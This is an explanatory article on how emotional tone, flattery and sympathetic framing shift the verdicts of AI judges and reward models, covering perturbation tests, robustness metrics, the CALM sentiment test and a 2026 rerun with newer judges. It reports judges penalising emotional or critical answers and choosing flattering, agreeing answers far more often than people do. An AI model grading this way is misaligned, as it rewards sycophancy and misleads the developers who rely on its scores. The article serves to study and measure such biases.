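# How emotional tone, warmth and sympathetic framing change the scores of AI judges

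## What a model judge does, and how a tone effect is measured

A model judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers written by people or other models. Developers use model judges to test and train chatbots because human grading is slow and expensive. A grade should depend on whether the answer is correct, complete and useful to the person who asked, but in practice it also depends on how the answer is worded. When researchers reword a good answer so that it sounds sad or angry, judges often stop preferring it, and this still happens with models released in 2026. In related studies, researchers change the names on the answers, add a moving story to the case the judge has to decide, or have the judge grade empathy itself.

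### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's prompt consists of an instruction, a question and one or two answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes the two-answer case as $P = (I, Q, R_1, R_2)$ and the verdict as $y = \mathrm{LLM}(P)$. In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared fifteen judges using the same instruction as *Justice or Prejudice?*. Under this instruction, the judge compares the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, gives a short explanation and ends with the letter of the better answer. The instruction includes warnings against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the assistant's name, but none about tone.

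Pairwise judging shows a judge two answers to one question and asks which is better, while single-answer grading asks it to score one answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods and notes that either can include a reference solution. Pairwise judging requires many judgments when there are many models to compare, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists yes/no questions, multiple choice, and pairwise prompts that allow one or two kinds of tie. A newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, writes no text and returns a probability for each allowed option.

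Most of the evidence on tone comes from pairwise judging. Ye and colleagues chose it because context easily sways scores given without a reference answer, and Lukassen and colleagues tested only pairwise judging. It is unclear how far their findings apply to judges that score one answer at a time, which matters because training often relies on such scores.

As a testing tool, a judge stands in for human voters. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. In training, the judge's output becomes the number that the training process pushes upwards. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the formula for a common version, in which the judge checks an answer $o$ to a query $x$ against a written criterion $c$ with a weight $w$:

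$$r(x, o \mid c, w) = \begin{cases} w & \text{if the judge returns True} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The choice of judge affects the result. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the final scores.

### Reward models and preference data

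A reward model is closely related to a model judge. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and replacing its text output with a single score for an answer. They train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled to show which one a rater preferred. Lukassen and colleagues reproduce one such pair, written in response to a question about how far the assistant is from Paris. The preferred answer explains that an AI has no physical location, and the rejected one is "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model gives higher scores to answers that resemble the preferred ones, and a chat model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chat model on the pairs directly. The rater can also be a model. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites AlpacaFarm,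 which simulated this kind of training with a model judge's verdicts in place of human feedback. If a judge marks down an anxious tone, its labels add that preference to the training data.

### The perturbation test

Researchers use a perturbation test to measure how tone affects a judge. They give the judge a question with two answers, one known to be better, and record its verdict. Then they change one thing that should make no difference, give the altered prompt to the same judge, and compare the two verdicts. To test tone, they use a tone rewrite, in which another language model rewords an answer to sound, say, fearful, with instructions to keep its length and conclusion. In an invented example, "The total is $160" becomes "I'm scared to even say it, but the total is $160."

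Ye and colleagues, whose benchmark CALM covers twelve such biases, set two conditions for a fair alteration. It must preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning, and it must change the answer noticeably. The first condition is hard to meet with tone. CALM's tone test compares two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other, and an emotional rewrite can also reduce clarity. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how much of the effect is due to tone would require rewrites that hold clarity fixed.

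A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same because the alteration preserves the answer's meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore pairs such tests with ones that invert the answer's meaning, where a reliable judge should change its verdict.

### Robustness, consistency and excess

Lukassen and colleagues use four quantities, most of them from Ye and colleagues. Let $n$ be the number of altered prompts. For prompt $i$, let $y_i$ be the verdict on the original, $y'_i$ the verdict when the identical original goes in a second time, and $\hat{y}_i$ the verdict after the alteration. The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that survive the alteration, and the consistency rate (CR) is the share that survive a plain repetition:

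$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i = y_i\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{CR} = \frac{\#\{i : y'_i = y_i\}}{n}$$

The sign $\#$ stands for the number of prompts that meet the condition in the braces. The other two quantities are the accuracy before and after the alteration, meaning the share of verdicts for the better answer $R_1$:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i = R_1\}}{n}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i = R_1\}}{n}$$

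RR is misleading on its own. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers. The researchers then rewrite one answer in each pair in a sad tone and ask the judges again. They also send the original 100 prompts a second time.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that stay the same after the tone rewrite | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Verdicts that stay the same on plain repetition | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
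| RR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CR | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| CR − RR | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Judge A changes a verdict only when the tone changes, while Judge B changes one in five whether or not the tone changes, yet the two are equally biased as measured by RR. The last row gives the excess, $E = \mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR}$, which is the share of verdicts that the alteration changes beyond the share that repetition changes.

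Ye and colleagues reported consistency rates (CR) alongside robustness rates (RR) but did not subtract one from the other. In their results, GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15 verdicts in 100 when one answer carried a fake citation (RR 0.846) and about 14 in 100 when nothing had been altered (CR 0.856). The excess is 0.01, though the comparison is imperfect because the citation test used only a subset of the questions. Correcting for chance changes also altered the ranking in the 2026 comparison. The median typed decision model looked more robust than the median language-model judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by RR, but in only three by the excess, because typed decision models seldom change a verdict by chance.

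Developers can't remove the noise just by fixing the settings. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 pairs ten times at temperature 0, which should make its output as repeatable as possible. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs. On the other ten, about a third of the repeat comparisons disagreed, for an average flip rate of 6.4% across all 50. The pilot tested one judge on a small sample, but Lukassen and colleagues (2026) found a similar range with five language-model judges, which repeated 91 to 98% of their verdicts on everyday user questions and at least 97% on factual ones.

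The excess underestimates the effect of tone when a judge is inconsistent. Suppose a tone alone would change 30 of 100 verdicts, and chance alone changes 10 of 100. If the two act independently, chance also reverses 3 of those 30 changes and changes 7 of the other 70 verdicts. The researchers see 27 + 7 = 34 changed verdicts, subtract the 10 that changed when the same prompts were repeated, and report an excess of 0.24 where the true effect is 0.30. If $q$ is the true share, $E = q(2\,\mathrm{CR} - 1)$ under independence. Without independence, $E$ still cannot exceed $q$, provided chance acts on the altered prompts as often as on the repeated ones. So the measure can miss a small bias in a noisy judge, but it doesn't show one where none exists. The correction hardly matters for judges that repeat nearly all their verdicts.

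An excess above zero may also be due to luck, or too small to matter. To test for luck, Lukassen and colleagues use a permutation test. Within each question they pick at random which of the judge's verdicts counts as the repetition, recompute the excess, and repeat this 10,000 times to see how often shuffling alone gives a value as large as the observed one. They call an excess a bias only when the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0.05, meaning at least 5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 showed a statistically significant excess and 43 met the 0.05 threshold. They acknowledge that this threshold is a judgment call and also report counts for 0.02 and 0.10.

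For a judge that returns a probability, a finer measure is the average change in the probability it assigns to the altered answer. A change in tone can lower that probability from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the verdict. Someone who only wants a winner can ignore this shift, but it changes the reward for anyone who uses the probability to train a model.

### Why it matters which answer carries the tone

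RR and the excess count changed verdicts, but they don't measure whether a change was for the worse, which depends on where the tone appears.

Suppose a hypothetical judge picks the better answer in 90 of 100 pairs and marks down sad answers. Researchers first give the worse answer in each pair a sad tone. The 90 correct verdicts stand, since the judge has one more reason to reject the worse answer. If the 10 wrong verdicts all switch to the better answer, accuracy rises to 100% and RR is 0.90. Researchers then give the sad tone to the better answer instead. The 10 wrong verdicts stay wrong, and if 50 of the 90 correct ones switch to the worse answer, accuracy falls to 40% and RR is 0.50. The judge applies the same penalty in both tests, but it causes errors only in the second. A judge that rewards a cheerful tone would make such errors when the worse answer is the cheerful one.

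Real judges show the same pattern with citations. Lukassen and colleagues appended invented references to answers, and most of their judges penalized those answers. The accuracy of the median typed decision model rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when the reference was on the worse answer and fell to 0.41 when it was on the better one. The paper points out that the rise doesn't reflect better judgment, because the verdict follows the citation and not the quality of the answers. CALM puts several of its alterations only on the worse answer, where a penalty for the alteration looks like robustness or even accuracy.

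CALM rewrites each answer of a pair in turn, so a single RR for the whole tone test averages over both placements. In the invented case that average is 0.70, which is not the RR for either placement. Answer order also needs a control, because CALM's released data always show the better answer first, and a judge that simply favoured the first answer would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order to prevent this.

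### Four things that are easy to confuse

Emotion can reach a judge by several routes, and research on one of them says little about the others.

| What varies | Where it sits in the prompt | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The tone of an answer | The wording of $R_1$ or $R_2$ | The verdict changes although the content is the same |
| The names on the answers | The labels, such as "Assistant A" or the name of a known model | The verdict follows a reputation |
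| The emotional framing of the case | The question, or the case that the judge must decide | A detail that invites pity moves a verdict on which it has no bearing |
| Empathy as the quality under assessment | The criterion in the instruction | The grade departs from what competent people would give |

Researchers call the effect of names "compassion fade", a term from psychology for compassion that falls as the number of victims grows. In judges, the effect involves no compassion or emotional wording. Sympathetic framing does add emotion, but without changing the answers being judged. If a judge has to decide whether an insurance claim arrived before the deadline, the news that the claimant has just lost her husband may matter a great deal to a decent insurer, but it doesn't change when the claim arrived.

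The perturbation test does not suit empathy grading, because it assumes that tone is irrelevant and counts every change of verdict as a fault. When a judge grades a reply to someone in grief, it should take tone into account. Lukassen and colleagues add a similar caveat to their own results. They note that in many uses a judge has no reference answer and stands in for a human's perception, and that tone and style may rightly count for more there. To evaluate empathy grading, researchers need another standard, usually the ratings that people with some training give to the same replies.

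## What happens to verdicts when an answer is rewritten in an emotional tone

In tests on maths and science questions, AI judges are less likely to pick an answer with emotional wording. They usually pick the clearer of two correct answers, but when researchers reword that answer to sound sad, angry or frightened, most judges switch to the other one. A cheerful tone causes fewer switches, but still many. Ye and colleagues measured this in 2024 with CALM's sentiment test. Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 and found that newer judges penalise emotional wording at least as heavily as the old ones.

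### The questions, the answers and the rewrites

The questions come from three public collections in which every question has a definite answer: GSM8K (school maths word problems), MATH (harder maths problems) and ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions). One question is how much a pen costs if a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much as the book, and the pen costs $1 less than the magazine.

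Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo each question with its official answer and asked for two responses of about equal length. Both had to be correct and complete, but the worse one had to lack clarity, coherence and attention to what the user needs. For a question involving a pen, the better answer works through the prices in plain sentences and arrives at $1. The worse answer also arrives at $1, but it includes the phrase "boom, you got the mag price" and ends with "dude". Some of the worse answers are stilted instead. In a question about a trip to the zoo, the worse answer calls a longer walk an "elongated duration of ambulation".

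GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the answers in four tones: cheerful, sad, angry and fearful. Each tone was applied to one answer at a time, either the better or the worse, so each pair has eight altered versions. One maths problem is to find the total price of a blue car that costs $100 and a red car that is 40% cheaper. The angry version of the better answer opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and adds "for crying out loud" when it reaches the correct total of $160.

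Few chatbots would write to a user this emotionally, so the test measures how judges react to an obviously emotional tone but not to a subtle one.

Five students with experience in language processing checked the rewrites for Ye and colleagues. By majority vote, they found the intended tone in at least 98.4% of the rewrites for each tone and placement, and no unintended bias in 93.0 to 97.4%. They did not check whether the rewrites were as clear as the originals.

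It is uncertain how many questions the test used. The 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, both give 500, but Lukassen and colleagues found tone rewrites for only 150 questions in the released data, 50 from each collection. The percentages CALM reports fit the larger number, because they are all multiples of 0.2, as 500 rewrites would produce, and one of them, 99.6%, is impossible with 150. Ye and colleagues most likely produced rewrites for all 500 questions and released only some of them. The difference seems to matter little, because the two judges tested in both studies gave nearly the same results on the 150 questions as CALM reports.

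### What the judges of 2024 did

CALM's six judges were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, GPT-4o's robustness rate (RR), the share of its verdicts that stayed the same, was 0.727 for cheerful, 0.343 for sad, 0.243 for angry and 0.355 for fearful rewrites. RR was between 0.970 and 0.987 when the worse answer was rewritten instead.

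The other judges followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept about 26% of its verdicts when the better answer sounded sad, angry or fearful, and 61% when it sounded cheerful. ChatGPT changed its verdicts least often, keeping 64 to 66% for the three negative tones and 80% for the cheerful one. Ye and colleagues concluded that language models tend to prefer content without emotional elements, and that a fearful tone hurts an answer most and a cheerful tone least.

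Chance explains almost none of the change in verdicts, since the consistency rate (CR) on these questions was between 0.970 and 0.999. An appendix table in the ICLR version subtracts RR from CR and reports the difference as the Bias Impact Score, although Lukassen and colleagues list this correction as missing from CALM. The 2026 study calls the same difference the excess. Over all tones and both placements, the score was 0.194 for ChatGPT and between 0.291 and 0.343 for the other five.

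Tone also stands out from the other alterations that Ye and colleagues made to the same kind of question. When they padded the worse answer with redundant sentences, the judges kept 88 to 98% of their verdicts. The researchers suggest that judges resist bias on these questions because the gap in quality between the two answers is easy to see, but the judges did not resist the change in tone.

ChatGPT's steadiness probably doesn't reflect better judgment. In 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo again with a different alteration, which turns the better answer's reasoning into nonsense but keeps its result. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict in only 62% of these pairs, compared with 97% for GPT-4o. A judge that overlooks absurd reasoning may pay less attention to what is in an answer, including its tone.

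In one example from the CALM paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared two responses to the question of whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both correctly said no. Claude first preferred the more formal response for its clear explanation. When that response was rewritten in an angry tone, Claude still found it "more direct and technically precise" but chose the other one because "the confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users". The formal response also wrongly places "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever", and Claude did not mention this mistake in either judgment.

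Ye and colleagues relate the tone effect to the affect heuristic, people's tendency to let feelings guide their judgments, and suggest that language models may have inherited it from humans. Their experiment can't test this idea because no people judged the same pairs of answers.

### How the 2026 study was set up

Lukassen and colleagues reused CALM's rewrites for the 150 questions, which gave them 1,193 of the full set of 1,200 altered prompts. They shuffled the order of the answers and set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it, whereas CALM ran its judges at 0.7.

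Seven of their fifteen judges write text. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o date from CALM's time, and the other five are from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash always reason before they answer. The researchers set this reasoning to low effort, and more reasoning might change the results.

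The other eight judges are typed decision models, a kind of model that was only weeks old at the time. TypeSafe AI announced its model Jev in mid-September 2026, and several companies released their own soon after. A typed decision model takes the material to be judged, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single step, while the ordinary model judges in these tests wrote explanations of 90 to 540 tokens. On the question about the distance to Paris, Jev gave the better answer a probability of 0.93 and the worse one 0.07, although the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

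Most typed decision models are built on language models. Five of the eight come from the Qwen family, and Perplexity made its Decider by replacing the text output of Qwen3.8-27B with a component that scores options. The median typed decision model costs about 37 times less per verdict than the median 2026 model judge and answers about six times as fast. This makes them attractive for producing verdicts in bulk, so it matters whether they share the weaknesses of the judges they replace.

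### Results by judge

The table gives each judge's accuracy on the original pairs and after the tone rewrites, pooled across the four tones. The last column gives the excess, pooled across the tones and the two placements. The medians of the excess are calculated from the individual values.

| Judge | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, tone on better answer | Accuracy, tone on worse answer | Excess |
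|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model judges of 2024** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| **Model judges of 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
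| Median of the five | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| **Typed decision models** | | | | |
| Jev 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Kev 4B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Tev1 4B | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Solar Decide | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| D1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Perplexity Decider | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Clef | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Clef Flash | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
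| Median of the eight | 0.99 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

A judge that picked at random would score 0.50. When the better answer had the emotional tone, fourteen of the fifteen judges scored below that. The tone therefore led most judges to prefer the answer they had rejected, rather than just making the two harder to tell apart. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 0.18 means that in 82% of cases it chose an answer that GPT-4-Turbo had deliberately made less clear. Both answers are correct, so it wasn't accepting wrong sums. Some of these choices may be reasonable, because an emotional rewrite can also reduce clarity.

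GPT-6.1 Sol's excess of 0.38 combines cases where the tone is on the better answer with cases where it is on the worse one. A tone on the worse answer changes almost no verdicts, so the excess corresponds to about 76 changed verdicts per 100 when the tone is on the better answer.

In the nonsensical version of the pen problem, the reasoning involves unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale before it reaches $1. The median 2026 model judge dropped the better answer in 93% of the pairs after this kind of rewrite, and in 80% when the only change was an angry tone. These rates are not far apart, though a judge should penalize nonsensical reasoning far more than anger.

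Sentiment was the only one of the study's twelve tests that counted as a bias in all fifteen judges. Lukassen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.05, but the result would also hold at their stricter threshold of 0.10, because the lower end of the 95% interval is at least 0.14 for every judge.

### Newer judges fixed other biases but not this one

Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, was the best-known weakness of early model judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, the excess was 0.37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.21 for GPT-4o, but at most 0.06 for the five judges of 2026. All the judges had the same instruction to ignore the order of the answers, so the improvement comes from the models. The changes their developers made between 2024 and 2026 did not bring a similar improvement on tone.

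The comparison across the years is fairly reliable because the two older judges had nearly the same RR in CALM and in the rerun, despite the differences in temperature and order. Over all tones and placements, GPT-4o had 0.699 in CALM and 0.69 in the rerun, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.804 and 0.81. RR fell for OpenAI, from 0.69 with GPT-4o to 0.60 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and rose for Anthropic, from 0.66 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.71 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Alibaba's Qwen models stayed level at 0.65 and 0.64, though the newer one is much smaller.

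The typed decision models lost slightly less accuracy than the 2026 model judges at the median, but the two groups overlap heavily, and the worst typed decision model (Kev 4B, at 0.22) is close to the worst model judge (GPT-6.1 Sol, at 0.18). Comparing models with the same foundation is more informative. Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare's Clef both started as Qwen3.8-27B. With the tone on the better answer, their accuracy was 0.41 and 0.42, compared with 0.27 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. So turning this language model into a typed decision model did not make it more sensitive to tone, and may have made it less so. But it made both models far more likely to follow a claim about what most people prefer, with an excess of 0.26 and 0.27 against 0.06 for Qwen, so developers can't assume that a typed decision model has the same biases as the model it was built from.

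### Results by tone

The table below shows RR for each tone and placement. The first column of numbers is the median of CALM's six judges, calculated from Ye and colleagues' rates for each judge. The next two are the medians from Lukassen and colleagues. The last column instead shows how much the tone changed the probability that the median typed decision model gave to the reworded answer.

| Tone and placement | RR, six judges of 2024 | RR, five model judges of 2026 | RR, eight typed decision models | Change in probability, typed decision models |
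|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, on better answer | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 | −0.29 |
| Sad, on better answer | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.56 |
| Angry, on better answer | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.47 |
| Fearful, on better answer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.58 |
| Cheerful, on worse answer | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sad, on worse answer | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.04 |
| Angry, on worse answer | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.05 |
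| Fearful, on worse answer | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.05 |

In these tests, judges penalized emotional tone, even when it was cheerful. A cheerful rewrite did not help the worse answer win pairs, as it would have if judges favored cheerfulness for its own sake. A cheerful rewrite of the better answer reversed 44% of the median 2026 model judge's verdicts, compared with 27% in 2024. Part of that difference may come from the choice of judges, but it gives no sign that newer models favor upbeat wording more.

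The only apparent exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which picked the worse answer five percentage points more often when that answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. For the other fourteen judges, the rate stayed the same or fell by up to six points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already picked the worse answer in 13% of the original pairs, so it was less reliable at telling the answers apart, and any rewrite could change its verdict in either direction.

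The design cannot fully rule out that judges reward emotional tone. Most judges already prefer the better answer in nearly every original pair, so a tone that helped that answer could not show up as additional wins. A small reward for tone in the worse answer might also be too weak to overcome such a wide gap in quality. A small penalty on the better answer would be just as hard to detect, but the penalty the researchers found was large.

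The two kinds of judge differ most in how they respond to anger. After an angry rewrite of the better answer, the five model judges of 2026 kept between 9 and 23% of their verdicts, while the typed decision models kept between 21 and 66%. Sadness and fear affected both kinds about equally. The lowest figure was 4%, for one typed decision model after a sad rewrite. The studies do not explain why anger matters more to model judges. One possibility is that they have to write out their reasons, and that scolding the user is an easy reason to give, as in Claude's dictionary example. Testing this would take a prompt that asks for the letter alone, which Lukassen and colleagues did not try.

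Judges don't punish every departure from plain style. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study by Yubo Li and colleagues, also from 2026, in which writing the worse answer more elaborately helped it and lowered Jev's accuracy by 8.8 points. So a judge may reward polish and punish emotion, and a result about one kind of style is weak evidence about another.

### Whether the judges react to the same rewrites

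When one 2026 model judge changed its verdict on a tone prompt, another changed its verdict on the same prompt 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first kept its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the prompt accounts for 90% of the variation in whether a judge changes its verdict under a tone. They take this to mean that some rewrites sway almost every judge and others almost none.

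That conclusion needs a qualification because, in the model, the properties of a prompt include which answer carries the tone, and this alone decides most of the outcomes. Any two judges that punish tone will change many verdicts when it is on the better answer and hardly any when it is on the worse one, so they will seem to agree even if they react to each rewrite independently. By a rough calculation from the median rates in the table above, if two judges shared only these rates for each tone and placement, one would change its verdict in about 70% of the cases where the other did and in about 16% of the others. The observed figures are 81% and 10%, so the judges agree only slightly more than the shared rates would produce.

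The typed decision models give better evidence of shared weak spots. For each question, Lukassen and colleagues averaged the change in probability over all its tone rewrites, which cancels out the effect of placement. They then compared these averages between every pair of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.57, the highest of the eleven tests they compared this way, and the next highest was 0.41. So the rewrites of certain questions move most of the models. Nobody has yet worked out what these questions have in common. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the questions may be hard for any model, or that their rewrites may change more than the tone. They suggest that finding out would require human judgments of the same pairs.

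### Changes in probability that leave the verdict the same

The probabilities of typed decision models reveal effects of tone that never reach the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues measure them with the mean shift. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the targeted answer (the one that the researchers reword) on the original prompt $i$, and $\hat{p}_i$ its probability after the rewrite. Over $n$ altered prompts, the shift is

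$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - p_i).$$

A negative value means that the model penalizes the tone. The median shift over all four tones and both placements was −0.27, and individual models ranged from −0.22 (Tev1 and Solar) to −0.34 (Jev). When the researchers sent the same prompt again, the median model's probabilities moved by only 0.003 on average, in either direction. Solar is noisier, at about 0.10, but its shift is still twice as large.

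The figure of −0.27 averages two very different results. When the better answer was rewritten, the shift was between −0.29 and −0.58, depending on the tone. When the worse answer was rewritten, it was no larger than −0.05. The models were already 79 to 97% sure of their choices, so the worse answer could lose only a few hundredths, or about two tenths with the least confident model. A fall of 0.04 or 0.05 is considerable by comparison, although it can't change the winner. The small shift therefore doesn't mean that the models tolerate an angry or fearful tone in a worse answer.

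How sure a model is at the start also affects how many verdicts it changes. Kev 4B and Jev picked the better answer in nearly every original pair, but on the maths and science questions Kev gave its choice an average probability of 0.79 and Jev 0.97. If both lose 0.30, Kev drops to 0.49 and changes its verdict, while Jev drops to 0.67 and doesn't. Consistent with this, Jev lost more probability than Kev, 0.34 against 0.28, yet changed slightly fewer verdicts. Jev therefore looks less biased than Kev if we count changed verdicts, but more biased if we use the probabilities as scores. High initial confidence didn't reliably prevent changes, since rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reversed about half of the verdicts that the models had given with a probability above 0.9.

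In the sentiment test and three others (position, fake citations and claimed majorities), the median typed decision model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts. Lukassen and colleagues sent each request in three formats, including one with a separate question for each criterion, and tone biased all eight models in every format.

There is no such figure for the ordinary model judges, because they answered in text and gave no probabilities, or for judges that score one answer at a time. Ye and colleagues used single scores in only two of CALM's twelve tests, which measure a judge's preference for its own answers and for answers it knows to be revised. Lukassen and colleagues left out reward models because five of the nine biases they took from CALM involve the order or labels of two answers, which a single answer doesn't have. The sentiment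 test is not one of those five, so a researcher could use the released rewrites to have a reward model score each answer alone, before and after the change of tone, and see how many points the answer loses.

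## Whether judges mark down blunt or critical answers and reward warm ones

The four tones that Ye and colleagues tested don't show how judges treat ordinary bluntness and warmth, since an answer can be curt without being angry or kind without being cheerful. The idea that AI judges prefer nice answers can mean three things. Judges may mark down an answer for its rude manner, or for its message when it criticises the user's work, corrects a mistake or brings bad news. They may also be lenient and approve nearly everything they grade. The evidence for leniency is good, the evidence on criticism is mixed, and there is very little evidence on bluntness. No published experiment seems to have had judges compare blunt and warm versions of the same correct answer.

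### One code review in two versions

Suppose a student's program averages a list of test scores and crashes when the list is empty. A blunt reviewer writes, "Wrong. Line 4 divides by the number of scores, which is 0 for an empty list, so the program crashes. Return None in that case." A warm reviewer writes, "Thanks for sharing this, and don't worry, it's an easy one to miss. Line 4 divides by the number of scores, which is 0 for an empty list, so the program crashes. Return None in that case and you'll be all set." Both reviews contain the same diagnosis and fix, so a judge that graded only the substance should score them equally.

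Two more invented reviews help distinguish the claims. One mistakenly approves the program: "This works well, no changes needed." The other criticizes it but blames the wrong line.

| If judges... | Blunt review against warm review | Correct review against the approving one | Review that blames the wrong line, graded alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| mark down a rude manner | The warm one wins | The correct review loses more often in its blunt version | Judges accept it more often if the wording is warm |
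| mark down criticism | No preference | The approving review wins too often against both versions | Judges reject it more often, because it finds fault |
| are lenient | No preference | No effect, since one review has to lose | Judges accept it, whatever the wording |

Leniency matters when a judge grades one answer at a time, but it largely cancels out in pairwise judging because both answers benefit equally. In this example, penalizing criticism does the most harm because it favours the one review that leaves the student with a broken program.

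### Flattery, politeness and confidence

The closest thing to a test of warmth is an experiment on flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each question so that it agreed excessively with the user, then rewrote it again to produce a new plain version. The judges compared the two rewrites. This is a better control than the one in CALM, which compared a rewritten answer with an untouched one, because both answers now carry any general trace of rewriting.

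Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. People chose it in about half, based on a majority vote of three raters per pair. With 100 pairs, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Four reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they often disagreed with people on individual pairs.

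However, flattery can change an answer's content as well as its warmth. One of the paper's sample rewrites, for a question about the benefits of exercise, opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful, but it also drops the plain version's reference to research. When the user has stated an opinion, a flattering answer may also endorse it. The experiment therefore can't separate any preference for warm phrases from a preference for agreement.

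The result also conflicts with the CALM tone test, where a cheerful rewrite made judges stop preferring the better answer in a substantial share of pairs. GPT-4o was a judge in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The kind of question may matter more, because cheerful interjections interrupt a worked calculation, while a compliment may look like part of a good reply in a conversation about someone's opinion. Nobody has tested this by giving the same judges both kinds of question with the same rewrites.

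Most research on politeness and language models varies the tone of the user's prompt rather than the tone of the answer being judged. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on exam questions in six subjects, with prompts ranging from very polite to very rude. Neutral and very polite prompts usually led to slightly more correct answers than very rude ones, but the differences were statistically significant only in a few humanities tasks, and never for Gemini. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reports cases in which rude prompts did better than polite ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, neutral prompts did worst, though the differences were small.

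*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) is closer to the subject because it studies a model that judges whether documents are relevant to a search. It varies the tone of the instruction to the judge across five levels and treats tone as something that shifts how severely the judge grades. The documents stay the same, so the study doesn't show whether a judge gives polite answers better grades.

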